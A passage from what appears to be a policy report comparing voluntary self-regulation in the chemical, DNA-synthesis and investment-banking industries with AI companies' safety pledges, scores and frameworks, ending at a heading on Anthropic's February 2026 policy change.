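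They needed something that makes a plant more likely to be in the programme but does not itself affect the plant's pollution. Their example is Dow Chemical. If regulators or local politicians push Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although the pressure in New Jersey did not affect that plant directly. Comparing pollution at plants with and without sister plants under such pressure can then show the effect of membership. To use invented numbers, if pressure elsewhere makes a plant 20 percentage points more likely to be a member, and such plants pollute 3% more, then membership raises pollution by 3 ÷ 0.2, or 15%.

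Because single-plant firms have no sister plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used two other predictors for the full sample: whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, and how common membership was in its line of business. These are less convincing. Firms that joined an industry lobby in the 1980s may have differed from the rest in ways that still affected their emissions a decade later and that adjusting for size and past pollution did not capture.

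The results they published in 2013 cover 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution intensity, which adjusts for a plant's size, rose by 15.1%, so faster growth at members' plants does not explain the difference. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase from joining offset nearly four years of that decline.

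The Dow argument assumes that a cleaner process developed in New Jersey does not spread to Louisiana. If it does spread, the argument probably makes the programme look better than it is, because the Louisiana plant would get cleaner for a reason unrelated to membership.

The same researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a very different result for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they count only accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Their published estimates, for 2,963 plants over the same years, are that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. For the kinds of accident the codes addressed, the estimated reduction was 5.75 per 100 plants. That is larger than the reduction for all accidents, which suggests that the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A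 simpler method that matches members with similar non-members gave a reduction of only 0.66, although even that would save $180 million a year.

This study used pressure over pollution as the factor that leads firms to join. That could mislead if a firm that rebuilds a plant to satisfy pollution regulators also makes it safer to work in. But the programme could plausibly prevent accidents without preventing pollution. A fatal accident hurts the firm's own workers, stops production and brings lawsuits, so a manager who learns at an industry workshop how to prevent one has good reason to do so. Routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours, so a manager who learns how to cut them may still decide not to pay for it.

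If that explanation is right, informal cooperation works best on dangers that are expensive for the company itself. The break-in at Hugging Face harmed another company, so it is more like the emissions case.

Self-regulation gave the chemical industry some of the protection it wanted. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company did more damage to the others after a major industry crisis, and that this damage shrank once the industry had formed a body to regulate itself. A firm could therefore benefit from this protection whether or not it had cut its own emissions.

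### Adding outside certifiers

King and Lenox suspected that Responsible Care lacked an informed outsider with the power to punish, and they contrasted it with the nuclear industry's inspection body, which had a public regulator behind it. By 2002 only 25% of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements, down from 87% in 1988, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest, and performance had levelled off in some areas. When Lenox's findings reached the press that year, the programme's vice president, Terry Yosie, said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new compulsory security programme included third-party verification. From 2005 the chemical industry's association required every member to have outside certification, but without a public regulator behind it.

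Two studies compared members with other firms before and after the change. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and detected no average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) followed 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

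These results weaken the case for relying on auditors to make a voluntary scheme work, but they do not show that auditors are useless. The law already required most of what the programme asked for, so certifiers had little to add. If members had been preventing accidents since the 1990s, certification also had fewer accidents left to prevent. The most likely explanation for the emissions result is that a certifier can confirm that a company runs the management system it describes without the company having to emit any less. The outside auditor in the White House accord would be in a similar position, because the accord does not specify what level of risk a company's controls must achieve.

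### How the White House signatories scored

Nobody can yet repeat King and Lenox's study with AI companies. They had ten years of emissions figures, which the law required both members and non-members to report. Researchers studying AI pledges mostly depend on what the companies choose to publish.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that signed the Biden-era commitments between July 2023 and July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 judgements. The whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague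 wording in the commitments.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who had the weights could run the model without its owner. The average score for protecting them was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

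A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments promised public reporting, so a company could keep the other seven without publishing anything about them. Silence makes most sense for security, because detailed descriptions of the protections help attackers. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to guard their model weights whatever they have promised, so the 17% is weak evidence of neglect. Secrecy is not a complete excuse, though, because at least one company published something on each of the security indicators without obvious harm.

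A point can also overstate what a company does. Fourteen companies received full marks for marking AI-generated sound and images, but many of them make no models that produce either. Without that commitment, the overall average would fall to a little under half. Meta received a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the commitment did not define how much was enough. Every company satisfied the indicator for reporting what its models can do, which companies also do when they advertise them.

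The score also doesn't measure whether the pledge changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the AI companies differ from the chemical firms, since the better performers signed first. But a company that promises what it already does can keep its promise without extra effort, so its high score is little evidence of the value of signing.

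The same problem affects the most encouraging comparison in the data. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes technical reports on putting safety commitments into practice, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other signatories. The members may have learned from one another, but they are also leading developers that would probably have scored well without the Forum. Separating the two explanations would take something like the Dow example, and 16 companies are too few to try.

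### Publishing a framework after Seoul

The promises made at the Seoul summit are easier to check because each company agreed to publish a safety framework with the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable. The thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024 and four joined later. In November 2025, eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had still not published a framework, by the count in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

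METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of the policies firms have published, does not count the documents from two other firms, IBM and Samsung. IBM summarised the governance practices it already had and did not produce a framework for severe risks. Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. METR did count xAI's first document, although xAI had labelled it a draft.

Publishing a safety framework did little to determine what a company would do. The Seoul text lets each signatory choose its own thresholds, much as Responsible Care let each firm choose its own targets for waste. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

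Those industries have had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A comparison within the AI industry avoids this objection. If one company adopted the best practice that any of the twelve had already written down on each point, it would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest on governance (who decides, who checks and who can object), where the best existing practices would earn 75% but the median was 20%. Governance should be the easiest part to copy, since it requires no new science and other industries have done it for a long time. If companies learned from one another, as the informal theory predicts, they would have closed some of that gap. One likely reason they have not is that a rule about who can stop a release takes power from the people who write the frameworks.

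The frameworks' wording also makes it hard to catch a company breaking its word. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and companies often promise to develop a safeguard later instead of describing it now. At Seoul the companies promised to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to the work (text reproduced in ETO's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*). Yet only Anthropic described in any detail a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues assessed the documents, not the companies' conduct, so a company may do more or less than it has written down.

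### The 2026 grades

The newest independent grades come from the Future of Life Institute, whose panel of seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The panel draws on company publications, news reports and a survey of the companies, and it judges whether a framework could restrain a company. The table sets its grades beside the earlier scores for companies that signed at Seoul.

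| Company | White House score, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Own safety framework published | Framework grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | Overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google | 77% | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Did not sign | No | D− | D− |
| xAI | Did not sign | Yes | D | F |
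| Mistral | Did not sign | No | F | F |

Of these companies, xAI comes closest to textbook symbolic compliance. It signed at Seoul and published a framework with thresholds, but the panel found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding". The panel also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Three months after the grades appeared, xAI signed the White House accord. It could have signed to cover for poor performance or because it had decided to improve, and the grades are too old to show which.

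Better-placed companies have milder versions of the same weakness. The panel recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and said it was unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release against executives' wishes. Meta had no mechanism for auditing its framework. These companies do real safety work, including tests of dangerous capabilities, and their failings mostly concern who makes the final decision.

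Two years after signing at Seoul, Z.ai and Mistral had still not published frameworks. The panel thought Z.ai's grade owed more to Chinese regulation than to the company's own efforts. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reported that Mistral told AFP the index does not suit its approach. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, so some safeguards that work for a company running its own servers would not work for it. That is a fair objection to parts of the index, but it does not explain why Mistral had not published the framework it promised to write in its own terms.

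Gradings like these are also meant to supply the shaming that the informal theory relies on. The Future of Life Institute says it publishes the index to create "reputational pressure", and ranking companies removes some of the smoke screen. Between the editions of December 2025 and July 2026, Meta's overall grade rose, those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, and those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba stayed the same. The index had changed some of what it measured, and pressure may have kept some grades from falling further, but these results do not suggest that a bad grade makes most companies improve within half a year.

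An index that rewards openness can also lower a company's grade for saying nothing. Tests of the models themselves avoid this problem. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan began publishing comparisons of how different developers' models behave. Such tests cannot show how a company makes its decisions, so graders still need answers from the company. Four of the nine companies did not respond to the Future of Life Institute's survey. Two of the four, xAI and Mistral, had promised at Seoul to be open about how they carried out their commitments.

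## Firms that never sign up

Mistral and xAI have at least made promises that outsiders can cite against them. A voluntary scheme does not bind companies that never joined. Even if members make up most of the industry, as supporters often argue, that share can be a poor guide to how much harm the scheme prevents.

### What 80% coverage is worth

Suppose ten factories each release 10 tonnes of a pollutant a year, and eight of them adopt a measure that cuts their releases by 90%. The total falls from 100 tonnes to 28. If a quarter of the members' business then moves to the two factories that stayed out, the total rises to 46 tonnes, still less than half the original. Each factory that joins reduces the total because pollution adds up across factories.

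Suppose ten suppliers sell a product that is useful to almost everyone but dangerous in the hands of a few. Eight check their customers and always refuse dangerous orders, while the other two check nothing. A dangerous buyer who asks one supplier at random and gives up if refused will fail 80% of the time. One who keeps asking will reach a careless supplier by the ninth attempt, and one who knows which suppliers are careless will succeed on the first. Checks at 80% of suppliers do nothing to stop that last buyer, and neither would checks at 99%.

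Coverage regains some value if each refusal puts the buyer at risk. Suppose the careful suppliers report the orders they refuse, and each report has a one-in-ten chance of leading the police to the buyer before the next attempt. A buyer who tries the ten suppliers in random order still gets the product 77% of the time. If there are 100 suppliers and only one is careless, the figure drops to 10%. This protection depends on the buyer not knowing which suppliers are careless.

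Biosecurity specialists plan for firms that never sign up. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out goals for the makers of synthetic DNA by 2030. They want more than 80% of the companies to screen both orders and customers, and enough uncertainty about the rest that a malicious buyer can't easily identify a lax one. The second goal is hard to combine with public rankings like those the Future of Life Institute uses to shame AI companies, because a published list of the most careless DNA suppliers would also help malicious buyers find them.

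### Made-to-order DNA

A biologist can send a gene's sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. Nearly all orders are harmless, but a few sequences belong to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Suppliers that screen compare each order with databases of such sequences. If they find a match, they look into the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Since 2006, journalists and researchers have shown that some suppliers would ship material they should have questioned.

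Five large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol. By April 2022 the consortium had 23 members, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a policy paper from a network of engineering biologists. A company must show that it can screen when it joins, but the consortium does not test it again. Jason Gammack, chief executive of the DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, calls this useful but "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

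The consortium says its members have about 80% of the world's capacity for making synthetic DNA. That figure goes back at least to the consortium's 2017 protocol, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, cites as the source in its *Common Mechanism to Prevent Illicit Gene Synthesis*. EBRC warned that nobody knows what percentage of commercially made synthetic DNA is screened.

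Later writers have taken the figure to mean that 20% of orders go unscreened, but some companies outside the consortium may screen, and some members may screen badly. A share of capacity also doesn't show how many companies are outside. If ten large firms held 80% of capacity and forty small ones shared the rest, a buyer would have forty places to try. Capacity is the right measure for pollution, but the number of careless suppliers matters more when a buyer is shopping around.

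Many of the suppliers are also in other countries. China has about 34% of the world's suppliers, according to the ChinaTalk newsletter article *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. The Chinese company BGI and the China-linked GenScript belong to the consortium, but neither the United States nor China requires every supplier to screen.

### What screening costs

Most of the cost is staff time. EBRC cites a 2015 estimate that screening flags about 5% of orders. A minor flag can take one or two hours to resolve, and a serious one several hours. At 1.5 hours per flag, a company with 1,000 orders would spend 75 hours on the 50 flagged. If a trained reviewer costs $60 an hour, that comes to $4.50 for each of the 1,000 orders.

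A screening cost of $4.50 is about 2% of the price of a $200 order. On a $50 order it is 9%, and a rival that skips screening can offer a discount of that size. The wage and the prices are invented, but screening does take up a growing share of the price, because DNA has become cheaper to make while skilled labour has not. The calculation also leaves out delays and lost sales. As Gammack puts it, "providers that skip screening may win the order."

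The ChinaTalk article argues that screening is probably not a serious burden, because software is getting cheaper and the companies with the most to lose would avoid screening if it were a real handicap. The second argument is weak, because those companies also have the most reputation to protect, as the large chemical firms did when they adopted Responsible Care. The article itself says that smaller suppliers who skip screening can undercut the major ones.

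Nearly all the suppliers and scientists interviewed for *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) said the biggest expense came from not knowing how much screening is enough. Companies can't tell whether they are spending more than their competitors, and scientists can't predict which suppliers will flag an order or what paperwork will clear it. A published standard would reduce that expense even for companies that already screen.

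Suppliers have asked for a law mainly because it would stop rivals from winning orders by skipping safety work and would tell everyone what that work is. They also share a reputation. Hovde and colleagues report that the industry fears even a near miss could hurt every company in it. Chemical firms were in the same position after Bhopal.

In June 2026 leaders of American DNA makers signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening and record-keeping, alongside the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped to organise the letter, announced it in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The DNA makers' signatures are better evidence that voluntary screening puts firms at a competitive disadvantage, because they were asking for a rule that would bind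 them and their competitors, while the AI executives were asking for one whose cost would fall on another industry.

*Double-Edged DNA*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argued that regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change when a technology moves quickly, and recommended industry best practices with government encouragement. The consortium's record partly supports this, because its members built working systems years before any binding rule. But the voluntary guidelines did not keep up with the technology either. The US government's 2010 guidance was still unchanged when EBRC criticised it twelve years later.

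### Whether a uniform rule would favour the largest suppliers

When an industry asks for regulation, people may suspect that its leading firms want to keep others out. *Competitive Compliance*, which the American Enterprise Institute published in January 2026, gives three reasons why this is unlikely in the DNA industry. Two staff members of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI rules, wrote the paper with a visiting fellow of the institute.

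Their first reason is the structure of the market. About four companies control much of the bulk business and compete fiercely. Dozens of smaller ones specialise in long or difficult sequences, where screening is a small part of the cost and customers choose a supplier for what it can make. In the bulk market, economies of scale already keep newcomers out more effectively than screening would.

They also argue that screening is too cheap to be a barrier, since free software exists and many suppliers already screen so they can sell to scientists with federal grants. Regulators could also fit the paperwork to a company's size. A young company that works closely with a few customers could document the checks it already makes.

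Careful suppliers can lose orders even if screening is cheap. Staff time rises with the number of orders, so it burdens large and small companies in proportion, but it can still decide a sale between two similar offers. Regulatory capture requires a fixed cost, which weighs more heavily on small companies. If certification cost every supplier $500,000 a year, it would add 50 cents an order for a company with a million orders and $50 for one with 10,000. EBRC saw this danger and suggested tying certification fees to company size. Whether a DNA law would entrench the leaders therefore depends less on the cost of screening than on the cost of proving that a company screens.

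Lighter rules for small companies risk recreating the careless suppliers that the law was meant to eliminate if they let those companies do less checking, and not just less paperwork.

### The proposals at the end of 2026

The United States has started by setting conditions for the buyers it funds. Under a 2024 framework, scientists with federal life-science funding had to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, and the White House issued it on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

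According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the new policy takes full effect in October 2027. Federally funded buyers will have to use certified suppliers, who must screen orders with systems that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Suppliers must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Unlike the consortium, NIST will keep testing suppliers after they qualify.

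The policy does not cover private companies and individuals who buy with their own money. A supplier that sells to both covered and uncovered customers may find it simplest to screen everyone. One that sells only to private buyers has little reason to start screening, so the suppliers a malicious buyer would seek out are likely to keep selling without it. A later administration can also rewrite the policy without Congress's approval.

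Two bills would go further. S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists a House bill of 31 August as still in committee. If Congress does not pass the bills before its term ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

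In August 2026, British ministers were considering whether to amend existing law to make screening compulsory, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. Until then, the government had issued only guidance, in 2024. The European Commission included screening duties in the Biotech Act it proposed in December 2025, but the act binds no one until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

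The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology warned in *Gene Synthesis Security* (2024) that if only the United States passed a screening law, customers and suppliers could move to countries without one. It also expected screening to catch mostly accidents and unsophisticated buyers, since a capable state could make its own DNA. Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet American requirements. However, those suppliers might not screen the orders they ship elsewhere.

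### AI developers outside the commitments

Every major AI pledge has left out some developers. The table covers the Biden-era White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the accord of September 2026. It includes the eight companies that joined the White House commitments in September 2023, listed in The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*, and the four that joined the Seoul commitments late.

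| Developer | White House, 2023–24 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Apple, Stability AI | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | No | Yes | No |
| 01.AI, MiniMax, Z.ai (China) | No | Yes | No |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot (China) | No | No | No |

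Only five companies have joined all three schemes, and one of them, Meta, refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. The two White House schemes were American, so a Chinese company's absence from them is weak evidence of its attitude to safety. DeepSeek and Alibaba were among 17 Chinese companies that joined a set of domestic safety commitments in December 2024.

The developers in the bottom row matter because of the models they release. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, now come from China and trail the strongest American models by some months. If the gap is six months, a safeguard that only the leading American companies adopt protects the world for about that long, until a similarly capable model appears without it. Defenders can use that time, but the signers' promises don't lengthen it.

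The gap may already have closed in biology. ChinaTalk reports that leading Chinese models are comparable with Western ones on tests of biological skills that could serve both research and weapons, but have significantly less effective safeguards. These scores make a general lag in ability less reassuring, though they do not prove that a model could help someone make a weapon.

Open release also limits what a later promise can do, because a company that signs a pledge next year cannot recall the copies people downloaded this year. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, points out that further training can remove the safeguards inside a model. Controls on the platform that runs the model can survive, but a downloaded copy on a private machine runs outside that platform. Signing does not rule out open release either, since the 2026 accord does not forbid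 it and Google and Nvidia have released open-weight models too.

### A new laboratory that has not signed

The Cato Institute's paper discusses what would happen to a new frontier laboratory that had not signed the accord. The same situation has already arisen with earlier pledges. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, two American laboratories co-founded by former OpenAI leaders, both started after the Seoul signing, and neither is one of the six companies in the 2026 accord.

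The paper's possible answer is that courts might treat the accord as the industry's custom and apply it to every firm. Someone harmed by a laboratory might argue that any reasonable developer would have had an outside auditor, because the leading ones do. The laboratory could then be liable for negligence even though it had signed nothing. A voluntary standard can thus acquire some force over firms that never adopted it, an effect that the two-firm calculations about fines left out.

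The paper concedes that this route is slow because courts would have to work it out case by case. It is also available only after someone has been harmed and can show that the missing safeguard caused the harm. American courts generally treat an industry's custom as evidence of reasonable care, not as conclusive proof, so a new laboratory could argue that the practices of six of the world's richest companies don't show what a start-up should do. Courts may be unable to act against a developer in another country at all.

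The start-up could also object that a competitor wrote the standard. According to reports collected in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg suggested the accord at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it.

### Which AI risks one careless developer can let through

Many harms from AI, such as bad medical advice, biased screening of job applicants and leaks of private conversations, grow with the number of people who use a system. If all companies start with the same error rate and those serving 90% of users halve theirs, total errors fall by 45%, even if the others change nothing.

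The same is largely true of accidents inside laboratories, even when a single one could be a catastrophe. If five laboratories each have a 1% chance a year of losing control of a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 4.9%. If four of them cut their own risk to 0.1%, the overall chance drops to 1.4%. The fifth laboratory then accounts for most of the remaining risk, but the other four have removed over two-thirds of the original risk. The reduction would be smaller if the fifth took greater risks to exploit the others' caution, as laboratories do in Gan's model.

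Deliberate misuse is different because the user chooses the model. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can avoid the most careful company, just as a buyer of dangerous DNA can avoid the suppliers that screen. The same applies to a criminal who wants help breaking into computers, but a delay of some months helps more in that case because software companies can use the strongest models to find and repair flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

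Labels on AI-generated pictures are partly effective even if some firms don't add them. If most image generators mark what they produce, people will recognise most casual fakes. But a determined forger will use a generator that adds no mark, and may fool more people than before if viewers have learned to treat unmarked pictures as genuine.

DNA suppliers can be a barrier to biological weapons regardless of which AI companies have signed safety pledges, because a person with a dangerous design from an unguarded model would usually still have to obtain the physical material. Closing the gap in screening among suppliers would therefore reduce the harm from every model, including open-weight models, which can't be recalled once released.

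## Firms that withdraw or lower their standards when rivals do not match them

Developers that stay outside a scheme also put pressure on the companies inside it. A company may adopt a costly safeguard in good faith, expecting its rivals to follow, then reconsider when they do not.

### How a sincere promise erodes

Suppose a safeguard costs a firm 6 a month in lost sales. If its rivals adopt it too, the firm gains 100, because it stops losing customers and the whole industry has fewer accidents. The firm thinks there is a 60% chance that its rivals are willing to follow. If they are, there is a 20% chance each month that they do; if not, they never will. The expected gain from keeping the safeguard for the first month is therefore 0.6 × 0.2 × 100 = 12, twice its cost.

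Each month without a response makes it more likely that the rivals are unwilling to match the safeguard. After six such months, the firm estimates a 28% chance that they are willing. Keeping the safeguard for another month is then worth only 5.6, so the firm drops it. If the cost of keeping it also rises by 1 each month as the rivals pull ahead, the firm drops it after three months.

A firm in this category made its promise sincerely, but it can withdraw the promise because it wrote the rule. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes to the company's safety framework, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but no public authority can block the change.

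### The SEC's voluntary supervision of investment banks

In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a supervision programme that investment banks could join or leave as they chose. The SEC already regulated the banks' brokerage subsidiaries, but no federal agency had explicit authority over the parent companies, which could take large risks through unregulated affiliates.

The five largest investment banks, Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley, joined the programme. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman during the financial crisis, gave part of the reason in his *Address to the Security Traders 12th Annual Washington Conference* (2008). A new European Union directive required someone to supervise financial groups as a whole, and the programme met that requirement. It also let the banks' brokers use their own mathematical models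 to calculate how much capital they had to hold.

In return, each bank accepted several duties:

- It let the SEC inspect the books of the parent company and its unregulated affiliates.
- It kept capital of at least 10% of its assets, weighted by risk, which was the Federal Reserve's standard for a "well-capitalized" banking group.
- It held enough cash and easily sold assets to last a year without unsecured loans.
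- It documented its system for managing risk and reported regularly on its finances.

These duties were much more exact than anything in the White House accord on AI, and a public agency checked compliance. But the programme set no limit on leverage, the amount a bank borrows relative to its capital.

At the start of the week of 10 March 2008, Bear Stearns comfortably met the programme's requirements for capital and liquidity. That week, rumours spread that the bank was short of cash. Lenders refused even loans backed by high-quality securities, and its pool of liquid assets fell from $12 billion to $2 billion in two days. JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy it that Sunday with financing from the Federal Reserve.

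The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (September 2008) concluded that the programme had plainly failed in its mission. SEC staff had known for years that Bear Stearns was accumulating mortgage securities beyond its internal limits and had not tried to stop it. They also knew that the bank's risk managers were understaffed, sometimes lacked expertise in mortgages and worked so close to the traders that their independence was in doubt. The SEC had approved four of the five banks, including Bear Stearns, before it finished inspecting them. It also let the banks' internal auditors do critical work that its rule assigned to external auditors.

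Cox responded the next day in the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), declaring that "voluntary regulation does not work" and that the programme had been flawed from the beginning because banks could opt in or out. The SEC closed it. *No more investment banks, says SEC* recounted that none of the five banks would remain an independent investment bank outside the Federal Reserve's system. Lehman Brothers had filed for bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had applied to become ordinary bank holding companies.

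### Other explanations of the failure

Cox argued that banks' right to leave had weakened the programme's mandate. A supervisor who fears that a bank will leave has a reason not to press it, which would fit the passivity the Inspector General found. But Cox was defending an agency that its Inspector General had just criticised, and his explanation shifted the blame from his staff to Congress. In his statement he named no bank that had left or threatened to leave. A bank that left would have lost its favourable capital treatment and risked restrictions on its European business, so the threat was weaker than it sounds.

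Weak supervision explains much of the same evidence. The office that monitored the banks had about 13 people, who worked mainly through meetings and informal discussions, and another seven carried out inspections. They had enough information to press Bear Stearns harder but did not. A law might have made them more confident, but would not by itself have given them more staff or better judgement.

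The standards were also too weak. The liquidity rule assumed that a bank in trouble might lose its unsecured loans but could still borrow against good collateral. According to Cox, no regulator's model anywhere had allowed for the loss of secured loans too. Bear Stearns would also have passed a compulsory programme with the same rule.

The crisis also struck banks that had no choice about supervision. In *A Brave New World For Financial Regulation* (2008), Cox wrote that the stricter rules for commercial banks had not kept them from creating the low-quality mortgages behind the crisis. Washington Mutual, a savings bank under compulsory federal supervision, failed on the day the Inspector General's report appeared. The comparison is imperfect because commercial banks also had deposit insurance and access to emergency loans from the Federal Reserve, which made a sudden run less likely.

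Cox had spoken more favourably of the programme before September. In May he called it "extremely fortunate" that the programme existed, because it let Federal Reserve officials see Bear Stearns' accounts immediately. In June he still wanted a law, but thought the SEC's arrangements with the Federal Reserve could work indefinitely without one.

The Inspector General did not claim that failures of supervision caused the collapse, so the case does not fully support Cox's verdict. It is stronger evidence that a voluntary scheme can collect the right warnings without anyone acting on them. The parallel with AI is also only partial, since all five banks joined and none is known to have dropped a safeguard because a competitor lacked it.

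### Clauses that refer to competitors

AI companies can relax a safeguard without leaving a scheme. Several have written into their safety frameworks what they may do if their rivals are less careful. The table compares four of these competitor clauses.

| Framework | What has to happen | What the company may then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Another developer releases a system with high-risk capabilities and without comparable safeguards | Lower its own safeguards for that capability, if this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. |
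| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Decline to adopt protections that the framework recommends |
| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework*, February 2025 | Tools available elsewhere already make the feared catastrophe possible | Treat its own model as below the threshold for stopping development |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, October 2024 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, while making the case to the US government for regulation |

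OpenAI's clause has the most demanding conditions, but how far it lets OpenAI lower its safeguards depends on the least careful rival. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a rival released an equally dangerous system with safeguards rated 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still keep its commitment, as long as the overall risk did not rise much. That condition is easiest to meet when the rival's system is most dangerous, because anyone planning harm can already use it. Open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones, so rivals may create these circumstances fairly often.

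Google DeepMind's wording gives it more freedom. The company recommends some protections to the whole industry and makes its own adoption depend on what other firms do, but it doesn't specify how many firms must act or how similar their protections must be.

Meta's clause affects how the company measures risk. Its framework reserves the strictest response for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a Meta model does not qualify if another company's downloadable model already gives the same help. Outsiders would never see Meta lower a safeguard, because the company would record a lower risk instead.

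There is a reasonable argument for all of these clauses. Withholding dangerous help does little good if people can download the same help elsewhere, and the safeguard still inconveniences honest users. The argument is weaker when several companies use it at once. Each can truthfully say that its model adds little to the risk from the others, while the number of models a criminal might succeed with keeps growing.

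### Anthropic's change of February 2026

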